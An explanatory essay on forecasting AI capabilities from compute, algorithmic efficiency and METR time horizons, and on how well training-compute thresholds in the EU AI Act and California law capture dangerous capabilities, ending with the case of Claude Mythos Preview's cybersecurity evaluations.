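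Sceptics argue that reasoning training produced a one-time jump. In their view, the training brings out abilities that a large pretrained model already has, so progress should slow once it has brought them all out.

Reinforcement learning gives this argument some support, because a model learns only from problems it sometimes solves. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a correct answer. At 0.01%, only about one group in 600 does, and almost all the training compute is wasted. Latent Space reports Brown's view that reasoning models became possible only after GPT-4. Snell and colleagues' finding that extra attempts hardly help on the hardest problems is consistent with this.

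However, a strong base model no longer has to be very large. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a reasoning model from April 2026, has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them per token. It scored 145.0 on the ECI, 7 points more than GPT-4.5. Small models like this may have learned from the outputs of larger ones, so their size doesn't show that developers can do without large models.

So far, there has been no lasting slowdown. In 2025, Transformer reported that researchers at Epoch AI thought spending on reasoning training could probably not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models still held in June 2026, but that was less than a year later, too soon to test this prediction. No model released between mid-June and mid-August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5 on the ECI, but Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, which Bogaart and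 colleagues reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November. That is above the score of about 168 that the reasoning trend gives when extended to that month.

This doesn't prove that reasoning alone can sustain the pace. The newer models may also have larger networks or more pretraining, and their developers have not published enough to separate the causes. If developers are making base models larger again, the continued trend is compatible with the sceptics' claim that reasoning training needs ever stronger models to work on.

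The amount of compute required is a stronger objection. In Jones's formula, each equal gain in playing strength takes ten times as much search as the last, and language models show a similar pattern. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score on a mathematics exam from about 33% to 66%. A 100-fold increase in test-time compute probably raised it from about 20% to 80%. At these rates, matching the second gain through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much training.

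Developers have quickly increased how long they let models work on a problem. Brown describes o1 as working for seconds, o3 for minutes, the OpenAI model that won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, and systems built around current models for days or weeks. Waiting time eventually limits how long a run can be, which is one reason developers now divide work among many copies of a model.

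Falling prices offset part of the cost. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of AI capability falls by a median factor of 73 per year. A different average, which leaves out an outlier caused by o1's high price, gives 27. Brown suggests that an ability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year. That drop would take a little over two years at 73-fold per year and almost three at 27-fold.

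## Forecasting from training compute instead

Training compute avoids some of the errors that parameter count causes. It includes only the parameters that a mixture of experts uses for a given token, and it accounts for the amount of training text. For the models with 8 and 65 billion parameters that are equal under the Chinchilla formula, a forecast based on compute would be off by a factor of about two, compared with about eight for one based on parameters.

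Other changes improve capability but add little training compute. Minerva's large gains on MATH came from a fairly small amount of extra training and from voting among many answers, which required no training.

### Effective compute

Forecasters usually correct for better methods with a single multiplier:

effective compute = A × C.

Effective compute is the physical training compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A, which is the factor by which better methods have reduced the compute needed for the same result since a base year. If developers use three times as much physical compute as the year before and their methods become twice as efficient, effective compute grows sixfold. A forecaster estimates how much effective compute a capability needs and when developers will have it.

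This assumes that A is the same at every scale and for every task. A may vary with scale when the architecture changes greatly, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's gain over the LSTM grew with compute. It may also vary by task, since Minerva's extra training presumably helped far more with mathematics than with translation. The formula also has no natural place for test-time compute. A forecaster can convert longer reasoning into an equivalent amount of training, but the conversion rate differs from task to task.

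### Bio Anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is the Bio Anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to know when developers could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The central calculation has five steps:

1. **Brain compute.** Estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to match the processing in a human brain.
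2. **Model size.** Assume that a network performing about that many operations per second could be about as capable, and work out how many parameters it would have.
3. **Training compute.** Multiply the operations per second by the length of a training example in seconds and by the number of examples. Larger networks need more examples, and scaling laws for existing networks give a rough idea of how many.
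4. **Falling costs.** Project how fast spending will grow, how fast hardware will get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms will reduce the compute needed.
5. **Date.** Find the year in which the largest affordable training run is big enough.

In a hypothetical example, a network performs 10¹⁶ operations per second and learns from 10¹⁵ examples, each lasting 10⁴ seconds, or nearly three hours. Training it would take 10¹⁶ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁵ FLOP, about a trillion times as much as GPT-3.

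The length of the examples is very uncertain. A model learning long-term planning may have to run for hours or longer before it gets feedback on whether a plan succeeded, so each example takes far more computation than predicting a token. Cotra ran the calculation for lengths from seconds to years. The report also included different kinds of estimates, such as the total computation in animal nervous systems over all of evolution, and combined them all in a weighted average. The result centred on the 2050s.

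The report's odder estimates mattered less than critics thought because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective blog post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Keeping only the estimate based on the human brain, with training examples lasting hours to days, barely changes the forecast date.

### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the whole approach was unsound, because the compute needed for a capability depends on the method, and the methods that will matter may not have been invented yet. The brain is only one way of producing intelligence, so its compute is a poor guide to what a different design would need. He also argued that assuming a steady rate of algorithmic progress can't account for a new paradigm. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with aircraft, which nobody could build in 1900 but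 several countries could build in 1920.

Yudkowsky also expected an earlier date than Cotra did. He thought that either existing methods would succeed quickly, or researchers would look for better ones and probably find them before the 2050s.

Cotra allowed for methods to improve. The report distinguishes gradual improvement from breakthroughs that make an impossibly large training problem feasible, and it projects that the compute requirement will fall over time. Yudkowsky's argument gives a direction but no date, whereas readers can check and correct each of Cotra's numbers separately.

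Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra was mostly right that progress would be smooth and measurable, because no change as radical as the one Yudkowsky described had happened by 2026. Yudkowsky was right that a forecast of the 2050s was too late. They disagreed mainly about how much compute a transformative model needs, which remains untested.

### One wrong rate

The retrospective relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Tom Davidson's later version of the model with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson predicted spending and the price of computation quite well. But they ignored the growing length of training runs, and they assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year when it improved by about 200%.

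The table shows how much this matters for a trillionfold increase in effective compute. The last column is a simple calculation at constant rates. Cotra's dates were later, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow.

| Assumptions | Physical compute, per year | Algorithmic efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to a trillionfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
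| With the rate from image recognition | 2.8× | 1.7× | 4.7× | 18 |
| With the actual algorithmic rate | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13 |
| With both actual rates | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 |

Cotra's main source for the 30% was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 until each did as well as AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The best design of 2019 needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of nearly 70% a year.

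Cotra lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Even without the reduction, the forecast would have been much too slow. Astral Codex Ten explains that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little room for improvement, and that the measured rate of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. This difference is also a reason not to use one multiplier for every task.

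Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model that had received the least attention. But the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as most forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who reviewed it, thought it was overconfident because it used fixed values for rates such as algorithmic progress, even though those rates are uncertain and can change.

With the corrected rates, Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043. Many current forecasts agree, but that doesn't show that the model is accurate. The correction also assumes that the rate of 200% a year will continue. Ho and colleagues later used the ECI to estimate a sixfold increase a year, or 500%, so even the past rate depends on how researchers measure it.

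### Extrapolating a capability over time

A forecaster can avoid the question of architecture by ignoring inputs and extrapolating a measured capability. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, does this with the time horizon, a measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long each task takes them.
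2. An AI agent attempts every task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half.

A time horizon of two hours therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, which is usually much less. The agent's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

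From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The seven-month trend would have given about 7 hours by then and 27 hours around December 2027. The comparison is rough because the old and new tasks differ, but a fourfold error is small compared with the errors in the parameter forecasts for MATH and GSM8K.

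Forecasters who allowed for a faster trend came closer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, describes a January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February, and in March Cotra called the forecast much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is closer to the January forecast than to the March guess, although the change of tasks makes it hard to be sure.

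Other forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid automation published in 2025, assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. Forum commenters in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that one of its curves put the 80% time horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 reached 25 minutes that August. But progress then sped up, and by November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, some of whom had helped write *AI 2027*, estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

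Small changes in the doubling time can move a forecast date by years. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of it from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), written with Halstead. Together with other changes, this moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### How much a time horizon can tell

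The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

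Long tasks are a particular weakness. METR's early 2026 test set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) estimated that the resulting uncertainty was often a factor of two in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Equal proportional increases in human task time are not equally hard for AI either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This doesn't explain the recent acceleration, because the horizon was already about an hour in March 2025. If anything, it makes the later progress more impressive.

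The method also has a version of the single-multiplier problem, because a time horizon measured on software tasks does little to predict performance on other work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful, and that the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard expected of an employee.

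*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a much stronger claim. It uses ECI scores to estimate an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, then compares that with the length of tasks that models complete in daily work at OpenAI and Google. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the real horizons at roughly 12 and 9 minutes. But Naam inferred the 26.7 hours rather than measuring it. METR's best figure in November was 27 hours at 50% reliability, and a model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so the gap is probably real but smaller than those ratios suggest.

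### Release dates and ratings

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested compute and time against each other. They predicted benchmark scores from either training compute or release date. In some versions they predicted the score directly, and in others they went through a general measure of capability:

rating = a × date + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c × rating + d))).

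The rating was either Elo, based on which of two models' answers people preferred, or PC-1, a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks. Using 38 models, they fitted each method to earlier models and predicted the scores of later ones. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of each period.

| Intermediate rating | From training compute | From release date |
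|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

For leading models, release date predicted scores better than compute whenever the forecast used an intermediate rating, probably because a leading model's date reflects both the compute and the methods available at the time. Compute was the better predictor across all models, including small ones, because a recent model is not necessarily powerful. The evidence is limited, since few models lead at any one time and some test periods lasted only two months.

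Pimpale and colleagues then used release date and Elo to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. For January 2026, they predicted 54% with a simple set of tools and 87% with the best ones. They expected scores to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April. The forecast was therefore slightly high for January and almost exactly right about when scores would reach 90%.

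That accuracy is surprising, because they had fitted the method mostly to models without long reasoning and warned that it might be too cautious. Part of the explanation may be that the data for the higher forecast already included programs that used extra test-time compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple tools and 62.2% with the best public ones. Forecasters could not have predicted that difference from the model's parameter count or training compute.

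For RE-Bench, which tests AI on machine-learning research tasks, the forecast had a much wider range. The model's estimate for when AI would match human experts was around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### If compute grows more slowly

A trend over time can continue only while its causes do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to time horizons if compute grew more slowly. Their argument has four steps:

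1. The time horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C.
2. Algorithmic efficiency, A, improves through experiments, which also take compute. Better ideas may get harder to find as A rises.
3. After a while, A therefore grows at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute.
4. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. If training and experiments take constant shares of the total, the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

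Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the time horizon. As a partial test, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in training compute but share the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute in close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, with some levelling off at the top. Ten times as much training compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

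Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model forecasts a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It forecasts the same horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend does.

The model assumes that compute limits algorithmic progress and that more research labour does not speed it up. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, and halving the growth of compute still slows the horizon's growth by about 45%. AI systems that do research could change it much more, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model would no longer apply if automated research could speed up progress without more compute.

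AI may already be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. If the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, models would reach a time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work, around September 2027. The slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues describe could still come, but models would be handling much longer tasks by then.

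### Whether rare jumps average out

The compute trend can remain reliable when architectures change, provided that improvements are frequent enough to average out. Suppose that efficiency improves a thousandfold in a typical decade. If this comes from about 100 independent improvements of 7% each, their number will usually vary by about ten, and most decades will bring a gain between 500-fold and 2,000-fold. If it comes from three tenfold jumps, one decade could easily bring one jump and another five, for gains of tenfold and 100,000-fold. The average trend would be the same in both cases, but it would be useful for forecasting only in the first.

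There is some evidence for smooth progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that there had been no very large jump, even though developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4. The time horizon's doubling time had fallen, however, from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

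New designs may also depend on compute, because researchers need it to test ideas and some ideas work well only at large scale. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, and reinforcement learning works on hard problems only if the model can already solve some of them. If compute grows steadily, new designs could therefore arrive at a fairly steady rate, and the past trend would already include their effect.

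Reasoning models are a good test of this argument. If they had been an ordinary jump, capability would have risen once and then kept rising at its old pace. Instead, the ECI trend became more than twice as steep, and the doubling time of the time horizon roughly halved. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, and a 3.6-month one multiplies it by 10. A forecast based on the long-run average would be too low by a factor of 3 after one year and 9 after two.

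The faster pace could be temporary. Developers started with very little compute for reasoning training, so they could increase it much faster than their total budgets. Once reasoning training takes up a large share of the budget, its compute can grow only as fast as the budget does. But METR's November figures show no slowdown so far, and AI's growing contribution to research could keep progress fast even after growth in reasoning compute slows.

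Reasoning models confirm that compute matters, because they use more of it in reinforcement learning and at test time. But a forecaster who extrapolated training compute in 2023 would not have counted test-time compute, and would have had no reliable way to convert it into an equivalent amount of training compute.

Astral Codex Ten considers the change of pace in 2024 too small to matter in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude. That is reasonable for predicting the decade in which a capability arrives. The error is serious over shorter periods, because at the new pace models make as much progress in two years as the old trend predicted for almost four.

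## Predicting dangerous capabilities from compute

The trends in the previous section describe general capability or work on software tasks. Governments are more worried about dangerous capabilities, those that could enable severe harm, such as exploiting software flaws or helping to make biological weapons. Several laws therefore set a compute threshold and give developers extra duties for models whose training compute exceeds it. These laws rest on an implicit forecast that dangerous capabilities will appear first in models trained with a lot of compute.

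### Why one ability is harder to predict than average loss

Scaling laws predict loss well because loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, and gains on many different topics add up to a smooth curve. A single dangerous skill barely affects that average. Suppose the skill matters for one token in 100,000, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1 as it learns the skill. The overall loss falls by only 0.00004, far less than the ordinary variation between training runs. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) points out that networks learn common patterns early and rare ones late, which means that much of what a larger network gains is in rare material like this.

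Many harmful tasks require several skills in succession. If a task has 32 steps and a model has a 90% chance of completing each one, it finishes the whole task about 3% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52%. A modest improvement in the underlying skills can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports how two models did on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute built the simulation and estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months later, averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

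Forecasters can't extrapolate from a score that stays at zero. Before April 2025, no model could complete the institute's expert-level security tasks, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. Counting completed steps instead of finished attacks can reveal progress earlier. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) notes that apparent jumps depend partly on how finely researchers measure a skill, but that choosing the right measure in advance is difficult.

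A model's abilities can also change after training. Hooker notes that connecting a model to a search engine or giving it whole books to read takes little or no training compute, but can supply the specialised knowledge that some biological and cyber risks depend on. More test-time compute has a similar effect. On the institute's simulated attacks, Mythos Preview's results kept improving as its token budget rose to the limit of 100 million per attempt, and the institute expects a higher limit would have improved them further.

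### The thresholds in force

Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties have applied since August 2025.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, cites Article 51(1)(a), which lets regulators identify powerful models through benchmarks and other indicators as well.

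California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish safety information about new models, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold but does not take effect until January 2027.

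The main federal compute thresholds did not last. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule, used the same threshold, and the Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) mentions that US rules on outbound investment also use training-compute thresholds, but those rules apply to investors, not to the companies that build models.

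### What goes into the count

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act covers the compute used for pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before the model is deployed. California's law also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run. Neither count includes test-time compute, which is used when people run the finished model. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate test-time compute, no existing threshold regime places a duty on it.

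Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute, because scaling laws describe pretraining and developers may fine-tune the same model many times. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, so leaving it out hardly changed the total. Developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning for reasoning models, so the broader European and Californian counts now seem better.

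Mixture-of-experts models complicate the count of training compute. Suppose a hypothetical model has a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Counting only the operations the chips perform gives 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds. Counting every expert for every token would give 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above both. Hooker recommends including all the experts, since the model's performance depends on all of them. But this would count operations that were never performed, and it would greatly overstate the compute used by very sparse models.

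Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is above a compute threshold. Epoch AI identified 33 models that had probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not rule out being above it. Where developers had published too little, it estimated compute from benchmark scores. When tested on models with known compute, this method was off by an average factor of 2.2, and by a factor of 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2. These estimates also can't be used as evidence that compute predicts capability, because they are calculated by assuming that it does.

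### A stronger model below the line

A smaller model with enough test-time compute can outperform a larger one above the threshold. In the invented example below, both models are given a problem whose answer a program can check.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (dense) | 50 billion | 200 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
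| Position relative to the EU threshold | below | above |
| Chance of success per attempt | 5% | 30% |
| Attempts | 100 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one success | 99% | 30% |
| Test-time compute, 10,000 tokens per attempt (FLOP) | 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |

The smaller model uses 25 times as much compute on the problem, but that is still a tiny fraction of the compute used to train either model. If the larger model also made 100 attempts, it would almost certainly succeed. The threshold sorts the two models correctly by what they could do with the same number of attempts, but not by what they do in actual use.

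GPT-4.5 used about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, more than six times the EU threshold of 10²⁵, but the small reasoning model Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B outscored it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The Qwen model would have needed about 560 trillion tokens to reach the threshold in pretraining, 32 times as many as Yandex used for its model with a similar number of active parameters.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data would probably not change this. If a larger model with 40 billion active parameters had written a trillion tokens of training text for Qwen, that would add only 8 × 10²² FLOP. Test-time compute is only part of the reason for Qwen's higher score. Qwen came out fourteen months after GPT-4.5 and also benefited from newer methods and data. The ECI measures general capability, so a higher score does not prove that a model is more dangerous.

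*Beyond Training* suggests that if a model that answers immediately needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training to reach a capability, one that reasons at length or makes many attempts might need only 10²⁴. Jones's formula for the board game Hex implies that the same hundredfold reduction in training compute would require about 250 times as much test-time compute, but language models have no such fixed trade-off.

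### How many models the thresholds will cover

As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. The low estimate of 103 is about three times the number of models above the EU threshold that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025.

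Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches broadly similar results. It projects the size of the largest training run, then assumes that developers will spread compute over smaller runs roughly as they have in the past. Its median projection is about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure ranges from 61 under its more cautious assumptions to 528 under its more aggressive ones.

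These projections count training runs, not the finished versions that people use. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, for example, count as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. A regulator who tests only the first version from each run could miss an improvement as large as the one from V3 to R1.

A threshold that moves with the largest training run would keep the number of models it covers stable. If it covered only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far, Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 new models a year to qualify. But a model that can help someone cause severe harm does not become safer when larger models appear, so a relative threshold could miss dangerous models.

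### Compute as a proxy for risk

Hooker, who led the research lab Cohere For AI, argues that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that fixed thresholds will probably fail to reduce it. A new architecture can change the relation between compute and performance enough to make an existing threshold irrelevant. Better data and test-time techniques also let smaller models do more. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score for a model with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Some harms, such as leaking private training data, already occur in models far below either threshold.

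Part of this evidence counts against parameter count more than against compute. Hooker notes that Llama 3-8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained the smaller model on far more text, so the gap in compute was narrower. Llama 3-8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Falcon about 3.8 × 10²⁴, or about five times as much. The smaller model still did better with less compute, but for thresholds that are ten times apart, a fivefold error matters much less than a 22-fold one.

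Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. They also agree that risk depends on factors outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

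Defenders of compute thresholds see them as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test, and can therefore secure the project against theft from the start. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Training also costs more as compute increases. At 2024 prices, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold spares small companies and academic researchers.

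On this view, crossing the threshold should lead to closer examination, and test results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. EU rules for online platforms work similarly. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess its risks, although its size doesn't prove that it is harmful. Heim and Koessler think Hooker overlooks this limited role and misrepresents existing rules, most of which already use compute in this way.

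Hooker's argument still applies to a filter, because a filter is useful only if it lets few dangerous models through. As small models improve, more models that warrant an audit will fall below a fixed threshold. Hooker also objects that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. That is a fair criticism of the numbers, but it doesn't show that another measure would work better at such an early stage.

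The disagreement therefore depends largely on where dangerous capabilities first appear. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. This is no longer strictly true, since GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but used less pretraining compute. But a compute threshold only needs the leading models to exceed it, even if compute doesn't rank them exactly. Epoch AI's list of models that probably exceed 10²⁵ FLOP includes the early reasoning models o1 and o3. It omits their smaller versions, such as o3-mini, which Epoch AI thinks are probably below the threshold.

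A new architecture could still undermine the filter if it let a much smaller training run reach the frontier. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* raises this possibility, citing state-space models such as Mamba. It also argues that thresholds give developers another reason to use less compute. So far, the measured gains from recurrent designs are around 1.5- to 2-fold, too small to move a leading model below either threshold. A gain as large as the one Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer could do so.

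Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. A few months later, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and progress on the ECI became more than twice as fast. The leading models remained above the EU threshold, so the filter still worked. But the same pretraining compute now corresponded to considerably more capability.

### Adding test-time compute or capability tests

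*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a measure that includes the compute used to run a model, because leaving it out understates what the model can do. This total is hard to use as a threshold because a developer does not know before release how much people will use a model, and a popular chatbot could use an enormous amount of compute answering harmless questions. The compute spent on a single problem is more relevant to danger, but users control it, and nobody can monitor all of it once an open model is released.

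Regulators can instead account for test-time compute by testing a model with tools and a large token budget, as the AI Security Institute did in its 100-million-token attempts. A result from one short answer is weak evidence of what a determined user could achieve. Even 100 million tokens were too few to find the point at which Mythos Preview stopped improving.

Hooker proposes replacing a single compute figure with an index of several measures, including tests for the specific risks a government cares about. Regulators would then examine the top 5 to 10% of each year's models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper that draws on Hooker's essay, also asks governments to state more clearly how developers should count operations.

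Capability tests measure the risk more directly than compute does, but they require a trained model, take expert time, and cannot separate models once scores approach the maximum. A model may also fail a test because the testers did not find the best way to use it. Heim and Koessler consider such tests better for deciding on safeguards and compute better for deciding which models to test. Both sides want tests to determine the final judgement, and they disagree mainly about whether compute alone should decide which models get tested.

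### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. They found it so good at exploiting software flaws that in April the company withheld it from general release and gave access only to selected partners that maintain important software. Anthropic based that decision on its own tests, not on a compute threshold.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of browser flaws that the developer had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. A forecaster relying on this test in March would have had almost nothing to extrapolate from.

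The jump looks smaller on a broader measure. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one score with an adapted version of the ECI method. On this score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A seven-month error is small compared with the errors in the mathematics forecasts, but it matters a great deal to people who must fix software before attackers can exploit it.

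Most of those tests measure how well a model exploits known flaws. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding new ones. In May 2026, 21 major organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, so part of the increase may come from greater effort. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as examples.

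The AI Security Institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, and its tests didn't penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

### Scale, architecture or training?

Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of the jump came from scale, architecture or training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the training data sources in general terms but gives no parameter count, architecture or training compute. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the later Claude Mythos 5, notes that Anthropic did not disclose that model's size, architecture or training methods either.

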